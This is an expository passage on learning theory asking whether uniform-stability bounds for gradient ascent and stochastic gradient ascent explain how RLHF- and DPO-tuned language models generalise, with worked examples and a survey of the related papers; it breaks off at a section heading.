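# Do gradient ascent and stochastic gradient ascent explain why fine-tuned language models generalise beyond their training preferences?

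## What does it mean to generalise beyond the training preferences?

A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text. Developers usually train one in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across a huge collection of text. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate example answers. Preference fine-tuning then adjusts the model using people's judgements about which of two answers is better.

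Those judgements cover a tiny part of what users later ask. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant built on the GPT-3 language model. About 40 contractors supplied the human data, and the rankings covered roughly 33,000 training prompts. On prompts from customers whose data was not used in training, the contractors still preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's about 85% of the time.

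Statistical learning theory offers one explanation for why a ranking of answers to one person's prompt might improve the answer to somebody else's. If swapping a single training example hardly changes what a procedure learns (uniform stability), its results on the training examples should roughly hold on new ones. In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, Li, Yi and colleagues (January 2026) proved guarantees of this kind for the best policy on a finite set of prompts and for two simple methods of approaching it, gradient ascent and stochastic gradient ascent. They offer the result as theoretical evidence for the generalisation observed in practice. How much it explains depends on which of at least three meanings of "generalisation" one has in mind.

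### One preference pair, two training methods

Given a prompt $x$, such as a Reddit post to summarise, and two responses, a labeler prefers one, $y_w$, to the other, $y_l$. The policy is the language model, which gives each response $y$ a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$. The reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is the model before preference training.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) begins by fitting a reward model $r(x,y)$, which scores a response to a prompt. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, in which only the difference in reward matters:

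$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If the preferred summary scores 1 and the other 0, the model predicts that labelers will choose the preferred one 73% of the time. Fitting the model means adjusting the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The fit is never very close, partly because people disagree. The InstructGPT labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues fitted reward models to the choices of some of the labelers. These models predicted those labelers' choices with 72.4% accuracy and the remaining labelers' choices with 69.6% accuracy.

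RLHF then changes the policy so that it earns high reward without straying far from the reference. For a policy with parameters $\theta$ and a single prompt, the KL-regularised objective is

$$f_\theta(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses that the new policy produces. It is zero when the two policies agree, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the penalty discourages moving away. The penalty keeps the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate and stops the policy from collapsing onto one high-scoring answer.

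If the policy could take any form at all, this objective would have an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The best policy is the reference policy with its probabilities reweighted by reward. Suppose the reference policy gives the preferred summary probability 0.2, the dispreferred one 0.3, and all other responses together 0.5. Let the preferred summary have reward 1 and all other responses reward 0, with $\beta = 0.5$. The preferred summary's weight grows by a factor of $e^2 \approx 7.4$, and after normalising, its probability is 0.65. The dispreferred summary's probability falls to 0.13, and the other responses' combined probability falls to 0.22.

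Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*, runs this formula backwards. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log\big(\pi^*(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The awkward term $Z(x)$ is the same for both summaries, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry difference. What remains is a loss that depends on the policy alone. Write $h_\theta(y) = \beta \log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ for the reward that the policy implies for a response, up to that cancelled term. Then

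$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(h_\theta(y_w) - h_\theta(y_l)\big)\Big].$$

In the example, the reweighted policy has $h_\theta(y_w) = 0.59$ and $h_\theta(y_l) = -0.41$. Their difference is 1, exactly the gap in reward, which confirms the algebra. Each DPO update raises the log-probability of $y_w$ and lowers that of $y_l$, and the update is larger when the policy still orders the pair wrongly. But the loss on a single pair keeps falling as the gap grows, so one label doesn't make the policy stop at a gap of 1. The optimal gap is finite only if there are conflicting judgements elsewhere in the data.

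The two methods also differ in their training examples, which are preference pairs in DPO and prompts alone in the reinforcement learning stage of RLHF. InstructGPT's 31,000 prompts for that stage had no human labels, because the reward model scored the responses. Li and colleagues study a version of this second setting and also assume that the exact reward of every response is available. The sample size in their theorems is the number of prompts, not the number of preference labels, which the theorems don't involve.

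### What gradient ascent climbs

Nobody can train on every prompt a user might send. Developers have a sample $S = \{x_1, \dots, x_n\}$, which theorists treat as independent draws from some distribution $\rho$. That leaves two averages of the same quantity:

$$J_S(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f_\theta(x_i), \qquad J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \rho}\big[f_\theta(x)\big].$$

$J_S$ is the empirical objective, which training can raise directly. $J$ is the population objective, the one that matters to users. A parameter setting that maximises $J_S$ is an empirical optimum.

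Independence is already a strong assumption with preference data. InstructGPT's labellers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, giving 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled those pairs as if they were unrelated, the reward model overfitted in a single pass over the data, so they grouped all the pairs from one prompt into one training item. The effective $n$ may therefore be far smaller than the number of labels.

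Gradient ascent (GA) approaches an empirical optimum by repeated steps in the direction that raises $J_S$ fastest:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \eta\, \nabla_\theta J_S(\theta_t).$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, and $\theta_t$, the setting that the optimiser has reached after $t$ steps, is an iterate. Every step needs the gradient on all $n$ prompts. Stochastic gradient ascent (SGA) draws one prompt at random, with index $i_t$, and uses its gradient alone:

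$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \eta_t\, \nabla_\theta f_{\theta_t}(x_{i_t}).$$

Averaged over the random draw, this direction equals the full gradient, but the direction of any one step may differ from it. In exchange, each step takes much less computation. On a set of 31,000 prompts, one GA step takes about as much computation as 31,000 SGA steps. Large-scale training often uses small random batches, which fall between using the full set and using single examples.

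Most machine learning papers use the term gradient descent, which is the same procedure with the sign changed. Descent on the loss $-J_S$ subtracts $\eta$ times its gradient, which is exactly the step above. DPO minimises a loss, so papers on it refer to descent and SGD, while RLHF maximises an objective, so papers on its theory usually refer to ascent.

### New prompts, new responses, new tasks

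In the narrowest sense, a model generalises when it does well on new prompts from the same distribution as its training prompts. Rafailov and colleagues trained a summariser with DPO on Reddit posts and tested it on held-out posts from the same dataset. GPT-4, acting as judge, chose its summaries over the human-written references about 61% of the time.

Generalising beyond the training preferences can also mean generalising to new responses. Preference training changes what the policy writes, so after a while it produces answers unlike any that people compared. Generalisation to these answers can fail even on a training prompt. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) describe how this usually happens. The reward model was trained only on responses from the model before reinforcement learning, so its scores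 become unreliable as the policy changes. The scores keep rising while the quality that a human would see stalls or drops. In a toy problem with a two-dimensional action in place of text, the true reward rose at first and then fell as the policy trained against a fixed reward model.

Their remedy refits the reward model to the original labels, weighted towards the kind of response the policy now gives, and needs no new judgements. With a one-billion-parameter model summarising Reddit posts, it raised the win rate against reference summaries from 63% to 74%, as scored by a larger reward model in place of people. The gain does not cleanly measure reward-model error, because the remedy also resets the KL penalty's reference to the latest policy. In a single-run comparison, that change alone accounted for about two thirds of the improvement.

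In the broadest sense, generalising means transferring to new tasks or kinds of behaviour. *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (2024) applied DPO with only English preference data, and the probability that the multilingual model mGPT would produce a toxic continuation fell from 46.8% to 3.9% across 17 languages. The size of the effect varied between languages, and the model's text became somewhat less predictable, as measured by perplexity. InstructGPT could also answer questions about code and sometimes follow instructions in other languages, although more than 96% of its training data consisted of English prose tasks and similar material. Ouyang and colleagues present this as a qualitative finding, without a success rate.

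Such transfer can also be poor. When Rafailov and colleagues tested their Reddit summarisers on news articles, DPO's win rate against human-written summaries was 36%. The win rate for proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm behind InstructGPT, was 26%. On Reddit, the rates were about 61% and 57%, but both the texts and the human summaries changed between the two tests, so the fall doesn't measure the effect of the new texts alone. The comparison also leaves out the model before preference training, so we can't tell how much the preferences contributed to the 36%.

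Stability theorems address only new prompts from the training distribution. They compare the average over a sample with the average over the distribution it was drawn from, and rare cases have little effect on either. If 4% of prompts are in languages other than English and a policy's objective is half a point lower on every one of them, the population average drops by only 0.02. Assuming exact rewards removes the problem of new responses, because the policy's score is then correct however far the policy moves.

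Theory that drops this assumption must account for the movement separately. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, bound the damage from a faulty reward model by its root-mean-square error on its own training distribution, multiplied by a factor for how far the prompts and responses have since moved. They show that this factor is at most the product of one term for the change in prompts and one for the change in the policy. Collecting more prompts does not reduce the policy term. In the summary example above, that term is about 1.5, so even a modest shift in probabilities could magnify the reward model's error by half.

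### Generalisation error and suboptimality gap

Even for new prompts of the familiar kind, "generalises well" can mean two things. It can mean that the policy has a small generalisation error, $|J_S(\theta) - J(\theta)|$, which is the difference between its score on the training prompts and its score on the distribution. It can also mean that the policy has a small suboptimality gap, $J(\theta^*) - J(\theta)$, which is how far it falls short of the best achievable score, where $\theta^*$ maximises the population objective.

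A policy with a larger generalisation error can still be the better one. If every prompt has the same numbers as the summary example, the reference policy scores 0.20 on each, since it gives the good response a fifth of the time and incurs no penalty, and the best policy scores 0.41. Without preference training, the model scores 0.20 on both the training prompts and new ones. Its generalisation error is therefore zero, and it is perfectly stable because no training example influenced it, but it falls 0.21 short of the best policy. A trained policy that scores 0.39 on the training prompts and 0.36 on new ones has a generalisation error of 0.03, but it falls only 0.05 short of the best policy on new prompts.

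Li and colleagues therefore bound the gap as well, by splitting it into three parts. Optimisation error is the difference in empirical objective between the policy the optimiser returns and an empirical optimum. Concentration error is the difference between the best score on the sample and the best score on the distribution, which arises from random sampling. The rest is generalisation error. Leaving the model untouched makes the generalisation error zero but the optimisation error large, which is why that model falls 0.21 short.

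A guarantee of zero gap on the regularised objective means that a policy does as well as the KL penalty allows, but the policy can still fall short of the maximum expected reward. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) defines one gap for expected reward alone and another for reward minus the KL penalty. In the example, the optimal policy for the regularised objective produces the good summary 65% of the time, while a pure reward maximiser would always produce it. The first policy's regularised gap is therefore zero, and its gap in expected reward alone is 0.35.

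The optimiser's role in generalisation is easy to overstate. If the empirical optimum does nearly as well on new prompts as on the training prompts, any method that reaches that optimum will generalise equally well, whatever path it takes. The path matters when training stops short of the optimum, or when several optima fit the sample equally well and the updates favour one that also works on new prompts. Pretraining, the KL penalty, which keeps the model close to the reference policy, and the breadth of the prompts may also contribute to the observed generalisation, so the optimiser's effect has to be separated from theirs.

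## Why does insensitivity to single training examples help on new ones?

A policy usually scores higher on its training prompts than on new ones, because training raised its score on exactly those prompts. But if swapping any one training prompt for another would have left the policy almost unchanged, then the policy does about as well on each training prompt as it would have done without training on it. Its training score is therefore close to the score it would get on new prompts.

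Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, turned this idea into a definition. Write $A(S)$ for the parameters that a training procedure $A$ returns when it runs on a sample $S$. The procedure has uniform stability $\varepsilon$ if

$$\big|f_{A(S)}(x) - f_{A(S')}(x)\big| \le \varepsilon$$

for every prompt $x$ and every two samples $S$ and $S'$ that differ in one example. (Bousquet and Elisseeff removed an example where this version replaces one. The switch at most doubles $\varepsilon$.) "Every" is a demanding word here, since it takes in samples that nobody would ever collect.

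A lookup table fails the test. It stores the best response probabilities for each training prompt and uses the reference policy everywhere else. In the summary example, each prompt scores 0.20 under the reference policy and 0.41 under the best policy, so taking one prompt out of training lowers the score on that prompt by 0.21, whether there are ten other prompts or ten million. The generalisation error is also 0.21. By contrast, if we average $n$ numbers between 0 and 1, changing one number changes the average by at most $1/n$.

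### The replacement argument

The proof that stability limits the generalisation error takes a few lines. Draw a sample $S = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ and one spare prompt $x_i'$ from the same distribution, and let $S^{(i)}$ be the sample with $x_i'$ in place of $x_i$. Both prompts are independent draws from one distribution, so exchanging their names changes no average:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[f_{A(S)}(x_i)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[f_{A(S^{(i)})}(x_i')\big].$$

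Each side is the average score on a prompt that was in the training sample. For the score on a new prompt, note that $x_i'$ played no part in training $A(S)$, so $\mathbb{E}[J(A(S))] = \mathbb{E}[f_{A(S)}(x_i')]$. Subtracting, and averaging over the $n$ positions, gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[J_S(A(S)) - J(A(S))\big] = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}\big[f_{A(S^{(i)})}(x_i') - f_{A(S)}(x_i')\big].$$

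Every term on the right compares, on the same prompt, two policies trained on samples that differ in only one example. No term can exceed $\varepsilon$, so the expected generalisation error can't either.

The argument does not depend on how many parameters the model has or on the shape of the objective. It does depend on independent draws, so it matters that preference pairs from the same prompt are not independent. The last equation is exact. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, calls its right-hand side average stability and stresses that the identity holds for any learning algorithm. The bound becomes loose only later, when the average is replaced by the worst case over all samples.

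### Why a strong penalty makes the optimum stable

Curvature is one dependable source of stability. It's easiest to see with a loss that training minimises. Let the training objective be

$$F_S(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(w; z_i) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2,$$

where each loss $\ell$ is convex in the parameters $w$ and changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. Because of the penalty, moving a distance $d$ away from the minimum raises $F_S$ by at least $\lambda d^2/2$.

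Suppose replacing one example moves the minimum by a distance $d$. Moving from the old minimum to the new one raises the old objective by at least $\lambda d^2/2$, and moving back raises the new objective by at least as much. But the two objectives differ in only one of their $n$ loss terms, so these increases add up to at most $2Ld/n$. Hence $\lambda d^2 \le 2Ld/n$, so $d \le 2L/(\lambda n)$, and the loss on any example changes by at most $2L^2/(\lambda n)$. With $L = 1$, $\lambda = 0.1$ and 10,000 examples, this bound is 0.002.

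Bousquet and Elisseeff proved bounds of this order for several standard methods, including support vector machines and regularised least squares. They also proved one for a method with a KL penalty, which chooses a probability distribution over a fixed set of hypotheses to minimise the average loss plus $\lambda$ times the KL divergence from a reference distribution. Its stability is at most $M^2/(\lambda n)$, where $M$ is the largest possible loss.

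This looks a lot like the RLHF objective, but their procedure chooses one distribution and uses it on every example, whereas a language model has a separate distribution over responses for every prompt. The KL penalty ties each of those distributions to the reference policy but not to one another. The lookup table above maximises the KL-regularised objective on its training prompts exactly, yet its stability never improves as $n$ grows. So the penalty alone can't explain generalisation to new prompts. Training on one prompt also has to affect the policy on others, through shared parameters, and a proof for RLHF needs some condition on how the prompts overlap. The proof by Li and colleagues assumes feature coverage, which means that the training prompts must span nearly all the feature directions that new prompts will use.

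A stronger penalty also has a price: in RLHF, it keeps the optimum closer to the reference policy, which lowers the expected reward.

### From the average sample to the one at hand

The replacement argument limits an average over all the samples that developers might have drawn, but they have only one. A high-probability bound holds for all but a small fraction $\delta$ of samples. For scores between 0 and 1, Bousquet and Elisseeff's version is of order

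$$\varepsilon\sqrt{n\log(1/\delta)} + \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The part of the bound without $\varepsilon$ is ordinary sampling error, which would exist even for a fixed policy. The factor $\sqrt{n}$ next to $\varepsilon$ can make the bound uninformative. If $\varepsilon = 1/\sqrt{n}$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the bound exceeds 2 at every sample size, but two scores between 0 and 1 can't differ by more than 1.

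Feldman and Vondrák (2019), in *High probability generalization bounds for uniformly stable algorithms with nearly optimal rate*, replaced that factor with logarithms, so that stability of order $1/\sqrt{n}$ is now enough. Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy (2019), in *Sharper Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, then gave a shorter proof of a stronger bound. In the form that Li and colleagues use, it is of order

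$$\varepsilon \log(n)\log(1/\delta) + \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

*A Tight Lower Bound for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (2020) proved that no general bound can improve on $\varepsilon + 1/\sqrt{n}$ by more than a constant factor.

This refinement mattered for RLHF because Li and colleagues prove stability of only order $1/\sqrt{n}$ for the best policy on a finite set of prompts, and the 2002 theorem gives no useful bound at that rate.

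Still, the logarithms are not small at realistic sample sizes. With InstructGPT's 31,000 reinforcement learning prompts and $\delta = 0.01$, they multiply $\varepsilon$ by about 48, and the bound also includes an unspecified constant. If that constant is 1, a stability of 0.02 already makes the bound nearly as large as the whole range of scores. These theorems are much more informative about how fast the error shrinks as $n$ grows than about its size at any particular $n$. Theorists are still working on the logarithms; *Logarithmic-Free Moment and Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* and *The Sharp Tail of Uniform Stability* both appeared in August 2026.

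Making a procedure more stable than $1/\sqrt{n}$ doesn't improve a bound of this kind, because sampling error then dominates. *Stability and Deviation Optimal Risk Bounds with Convergence Rate O(1/n)* (2021) used uniform stability to prove that the suboptimality gap can shrink faster, at a rate of order $\log n / n$ with high probability.

### Two runs that differ in one example

So far the training procedure has returned an exact optimum, but in practice an optimiser stops after some number of steps. Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, bounded the stability of these steps. Their procedure is random, so they compare losses averaged over its random draws.

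Suppose two runs of stochastic gradient descent start from the same parameters and draw the same positions from their datasets, which are identical except at one position. Let $\delta_t$ be the distance between their parameters after $t$ steps, so $\delta_0 = 0$. As before, the loss changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, so no gradient is longer than $L$.

With probability $1 - 1/n$, both runs draw an example that the datasets share. If the loss is convex and smooth and the step is small enough, a gradient step on the same function never pushes two points further apart, so the distance doesn't grow. With probability $1/n$, the runs draw the example that differs. Each then moves by at most $\eta_t L$, possibly in opposite directions, and the distance grows by at most $2\eta_t L$. On average, then,

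$$\mathbb{E}[\delta_{t+1}] \le \mathbb{E}[\delta_t] + \frac{2L\eta_t}{n}.$$

Adding this up over $T$ steps and multiplying by $L$, to turn distance into loss, gives the convex bound:

$$\varepsilon \le \frac{2L^2}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\eta_t.$$

With $L = 1$, a constant step size of 0.01 and 10,000 examples, one pass over the data takes 10,000 steps, so the step sizes add up to 100 and the bound is 0.02. After ten passes, the bound is 0.2.

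Oddly, more data would not change these figures. A pass over $n$ examples takes $n$ steps, so $n$ cancels and each pass adds $2L^2\eta$ to the bound. The benefit of a larger sample comes from taking smaller steps. Hardt and colleagues worked out the best compromise between stability and getting close to the optimum, for the average of a run's iterates. If $D$ is the distance from the starting point to the empirical optimum, the expected loss on new examples exceeds the expected best training loss by at most

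$$\frac{DL}{\sqrt{n}}\sqrt{\frac{n+2T}{T}}.$$

The second square root is $\sqrt{3}$ after one pass and falls towards $\sqrt{2}$ as training continues. Long training therefore does no harm in this setting, provided the steps shrink enough to limit their sum.

With strong convexity, the kind of curvature that the penalty above supplied, the bound no longer depends on the number of steps. Each step on a shared example pulls the two runs closer together, which offsets the occasional step that pushes them apart. With a suitable constant step size, and with projection to keep the parameters in a bounded region, the bound is $2L^2/(\lambda n)$, the same as for the exact optimum.

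Neural networks are not convex, and Li and colleagues treat even the simple policies in their theorems as a non-convex problem. Here a shared step can drive the two runs apart. It can multiply their distance by as much as $1 + \eta_t s$, where $s$ is the most that the gradient changes per unit of distance, and with constant steps this compounds exponentially. Hardt and colleagues deal with it by shrinking the steps at least as fast as $c/t$ for some constant $c$. They also use the fact that the runs stay identical until they first draw the differing example. The chance that this happens within the first $t_0$ steps is at most $t_0/n$, so the runs usually separate late, when the steps are already small. For a loss between 0 and 1, with $q = sc$, the result is

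$$\varepsilon \le \frac{1 + 1/q}{n-1}\,(2cL^2)^{\frac{1}{q+1}}\;T^{\frac{q}{q+1}}.$$

The table works out the bounds for $L = 1$ and $n = 10{,}000$, with $c = 1$ in the non-convex rows.

| Loss and step size | One pass | Ten passes |
|---|---|---|
| Convex, constant steps of 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| Strongly convex with $\lambda = 0.1$, constant steps of 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Non-convex with $s = 1$, steps of $1/t$ | 0.03 | 0.09 |
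| Non-convex with $s = 9$, steps of $1/t$ | 0.47 | above 1 |

A rougher loss surface makes the non-convex guarantee useless within a few passes, even though 10,000 steps of size $1/t$ add up to only about 10, compared with 100 for the constant steps. Extra steps also weaken the guarantee, whereas Li and colleagues find that they improve stability in RLHF.

Stability is harder to guarantee for full gradient descent on a non-convex loss. Every step uses every example, so two runs whose training sets differ in one example start to diverge at the first step. Hardt and colleagues could not prove any reasonable stability bound for this case, and they argue that the method is not uniformly stable. A guarantee for gradient ascent on a non-convex objective therefore has to depend on some special property of that objective.

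They also ran the two-run comparison, with the same random seed and one example swapped, on three real image classifiers and a small language model, an LSTM (a type of recurrent network) trained on 929,000 words of text. The distance between the two runs' parameters grew more slowly than linearly, even where the theory allows exponential growth. When they swapped the example at the start of training instead of later, the distance could grow much faster, which is consistent with the proof. In an image classifier, halving the step size roughly halved the generalisation error.

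Parameter distance and generalisation error often rose together, which Hardt and colleagues take as a sign that the two are closely related. But both tend to grow during training, so they would rise together even if they had little to do with each other.

### The random-label objection

An experiment by Zhang and colleagues (2016) poses a serious problem for this line of explanation. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, they replaced every label in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, with a random one. Stochastic gradient descent, with its settings unchanged, still fitted the training set perfectly, but the error on test images was about 90%, the same as guessing.

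That is a generalisation error of 0.9. By the replacement argument, the uniform stability of this training procedure can't be better than about 0.9 either. Because the definition covers every possible dataset, the same limit applies when the labels are correct. For a network that learns well from real labels, uniform stability therefore guarantees only that training and test error differ by no more than about 0.9, which is too weak to be useful. A better proof can't tighten this guarantee, because any valid bound on uniform stability has to allow for the random labels.

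The experiment is consistent with Hardt and colleagues' theorems, but it implies that, for networks like these, the constants or the number of steps must be large enough to make the bounds uninformative. It is harder to reconcile with their broader suggestion that models which train quickly will generalise, because the random labels required no change to the learning-rate schedule and the network converged quickly once it began to fit them.

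*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) discusses a rival explanation, the classical idea that a model generalises because it can represent only simple patterns. If that were so, the network would have had a high training error on random labels, but it was able to fit them. Adding explicit regularisation to the classical explanation doesn't solve this problem, since Zhang and colleagues found it to be "neither necessary nor by itself sufficient for controlling generalization error".

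The objection also applies directly to DPO. If each preference label were decided by a coin toss, a worst-case stability bound over all labelled datasets would be the same as for real judgements. Li and colleagues' setting has no labels, but the reward plays a similar role. Their guarantee assumes that the true reward is a linear function of fixed features, and rewards assigned at random to each response would generally violate that assumption. The objection in its original form therefore doesn't apply to the theorem, but much of the explanation then lies in the assumption that the features already suit the reward, rather than in the optimiser.

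### Stability on realistic data

An obvious reply is to stop asking for stability on every conceivable dataset. Kuzborskij and Lampert (2017), in *Data-Dependent Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, average over the distribution that the data come from. The argument above treated every gradient as if it had the maximum length $L$. Kuzborskij and Lampert instead bound the gradients that the optimiser can expect to meet:

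$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \eta_t \|\nabla f_t\|\Big] \le 2\sqrt{\Big(\sum_t \eta_t\Big)\Big(R(w_1) - \inf R + \frac{s\sigma^2}{2}\sum_t \eta_t^2\Big)} + \sigma\sum_t \eta_t.$$

Here $\nabla f_t$ is the gradient used at step $t$, $R$ is the average loss over the whole distribution, and $w_1$ is the starting point. The gradient noise $\sigma$ is how far one example's gradient typically lies from the average gradient.

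In the earlier example of 10,000 steps of 0.01, the worst-case total was 100. If $s = 1$, $\sigma = 0.1$ and the starting loss is 0.5 above the best possible, the total is about 24, and in the convex case the stability bound falls from 0.02 to about 0.005. If the starting loss is only 0.05 above the best possible, the bound falls further, to about 0.003. Preference fine-tuning starts from a model that is already competent, so on this account its stability is partly due to pretraining.

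With random labels, the starting loss can't be far above the best possible, because there is nothing to learn. But the individual gradients keep pointing in unrelated directions, so $\sigma$ presumably stays large, which could make the bound different for real and random labels. This only partly answers the objection, because the derivation assumes each example is new when the optimiser uses it. That is true only during the first pass, and a network usually needs many passes to fit its training set perfectly.

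Lei and Ying (2020), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Stability and Generalization for Stochastic Gradient Descent*, measure how far the parameters move when one example changes, averaged over datasets and over the choice of example. One version of their condition is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big\|A(S) - A(S^{(i)})\big\|^2\Big] \le \varepsilon^2.$$

This removes the assumption that gradients have a maximum length and gives better bounds when the final model's loss is small. *Stability and Generalization Analysis of Gradient Methods for Shallow Neural Networks* (2022) applies the same measure to shallow networks.

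The more averaging a definition of stability involves, the closer it comes to average stability, which exactly equals the expected generalisation error. Saying that a network generalises because it is stable on average therefore only restates the observation. Explaining the generalisation requires an independent reason for the stability, such as curvature, small steps or a good starting point.

Researchers have recently tried to make these quantities measurable. *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (2026) considers swapping one training example and splits the resulting change in a test prediction into two parts, both computable for a particular run. One part is the effect of the swapped example's initial gradient. The other is the resulting change in how training on the remaining examples affects the test prediction. *Stabilizing black-box algorithms through task-oriented randomization*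 (2026) measures sensitivity more directly, by dropping a training example and recording how much a model's predictions change. For both a neural network and a regularised logistic regression, adding more noise to the procedure made the predictions more sensitive to the missing example. Tests like these can show that a claimed value of $\varepsilon$ is too small, but they can't establish uniform stability, because its definition covers every dataset and an experiment covers only a few.

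## How is the guarantee carried over to gradient ascent and stochastic gradient ascent?

Li and colleagues' stability guarantee of order $1/\sqrt{n}$ applies to an exact empirical optimum. Training almost never reaches one, so they extend the guarantee to the point where the optimiser stops. They first show that any parameter setting with a small enough gradient scores nearly as well as an empirical optimum, on both new and old prompts. Then they count how many steps it takes to make the gradient that small.

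Their policies are log-linear: they multiply the reference policy's probabilities by $e^{\langle\theta,\phi(x,y)\rangle}$, with fixed features $\phi(x,y)$, and rescale. With a true reward of $\langle\theta^*,\phi(x,y)\rangle$ and $\beta = 1$, the gradient is

$$\nabla J_S(\theta) = V_S(\theta)\,(\theta^* - \theta),$$

where $V_S(\theta)$ is the covariance matrix of the features under the current policy, averaged over the training prompts. Its eigenvalues are positive in the covered directions, which the differences between responses to the training prompts span, and zero in the rest. Under feature coverage, the uncovered part of any new feature vector (the residual) has length at most $\varepsilon_n$, which shrinks like $1/n$.

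### The three parts of the gap

Let $\theta_T$ be the policy that the optimiser returns after $T$ steps and $\theta_S^*$ an empirical optimum. In symbols, the three-part bound on the suboptimality gap is

$$\underbrace{|J(\theta_T) - J_S(\theta_T)|}_{\text{generalisation}} + \underbrace{|J_S(\theta_T) - J_S(\theta_S^*)|}_{\text{optimisation}} + \underbrace{|J_S(\theta_S^*) - J(\theta^*)|}_{\text{concentration}}.$$

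The concentration error does not depend on the optimiser. With a linear reward, the formula for the best policy gives exactly the log-linear policy with parameters $\theta^*$. This makes $\theta^*$ the best setting for every individual prompt and therefore also an empirical optimum, so $J_S(\theta_S^*) = J_S(\theta^*)$. The error is therefore the difference between an average of $n$ independent numbers and its expected value, which Hoeffding's inequality limits to order $1/\sqrt{n}$.

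An exact optimum has no optimisation error, but a policy that has not finished training usually does. Li and colleagues must bound the generalisation error of such a policy too. They handle both errors with Lemma 6 in their appendix.

### Small gradients, similar scores

Lemma 6 applies to log-linear policies, provided the eigenvalues are not too small. If two parameter settings $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ both have small gradients on the training prompts, their objectives are close on every prompt, including new ones. This rules out small gradients at a poor local optimum or on a plateau, which can occur for policies in general.

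Suppose the gradient at $\theta_1$ has length at most $g_1$, and the smallest positive eigenvalue of $V_S(\theta_1)$ is $\mu_1$. By the gradient formula, the covered part of $\theta^* - \theta_1$ then has length at most $g_1/\mu_1$. The same goes for $\theta_2$, so in the covered directions both settings are close to $\theta^*$ and hence to each other. In the uncovered directions they may be far apart, but feature coverage ensures that new prompts hardly use those directions. If $C$ is the greatest length of a feature vector and $R$ the greatest length of a parameter vector, then for every prompt and response

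$$|\langle\phi(x,y),\,\theta_1-\theta_2\rangle| \;\le\; u = C\left(\frac{g_1}{\mu_1}+\frac{g_2}{\mu_2}\right) + 2R\varepsilon_n.$$

(Li and colleagues take a slightly longer route, which multiplies the first term by the ratio of the largest to the smallest positive eigenvalue at the empirical optimum.) They then turn this into a bound on the objectives:

$$|f_{\theta_1}(x)-f_{\theta_2}(x)| \le 2u + 2RC\sqrt{2u}.$$

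The square root comes from bounding the KL divergence between the two policies by $2u$ and then applying Pinsker's inequality, which limits the difference between two distributions by the square root of their divergence. This makes the guarantee looser than it needs to be, because the divergence between two log-linear policies is of second order in $u$. Since $\theta^*$ is best for every prompt, the shortfall of any other setting on prompt $x$ is exactly the KL divergence of its policy from the best one. If $|\langle\phi,\theta-\theta^*\rangle|$ is at most $u$ for every response, that divergence is at most $u^2/2$. This is usual near a maximum, where a small displacement lowers the objective very little.

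For example, suppose that $C = 1$ and that both $\theta^*$ and the starting point have length at most $D = 1$. Li and colleagues show that no iterate is then longer than $3D$, so $R = 3$. Let the smallest positive eigenvalue be 0.01 and ignore the residual. Comparing a policy whose gradient is 0.003 with an exact optimum gives $u = 0.3$. The square-root bound then allows the scores to differ by 5.2, while the second-order bound allows a difference of only 0.045. No iterate can score more than 2 below the best score in this example, so the square-root bound is uninformative here.

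### How fast the gradient shrinks

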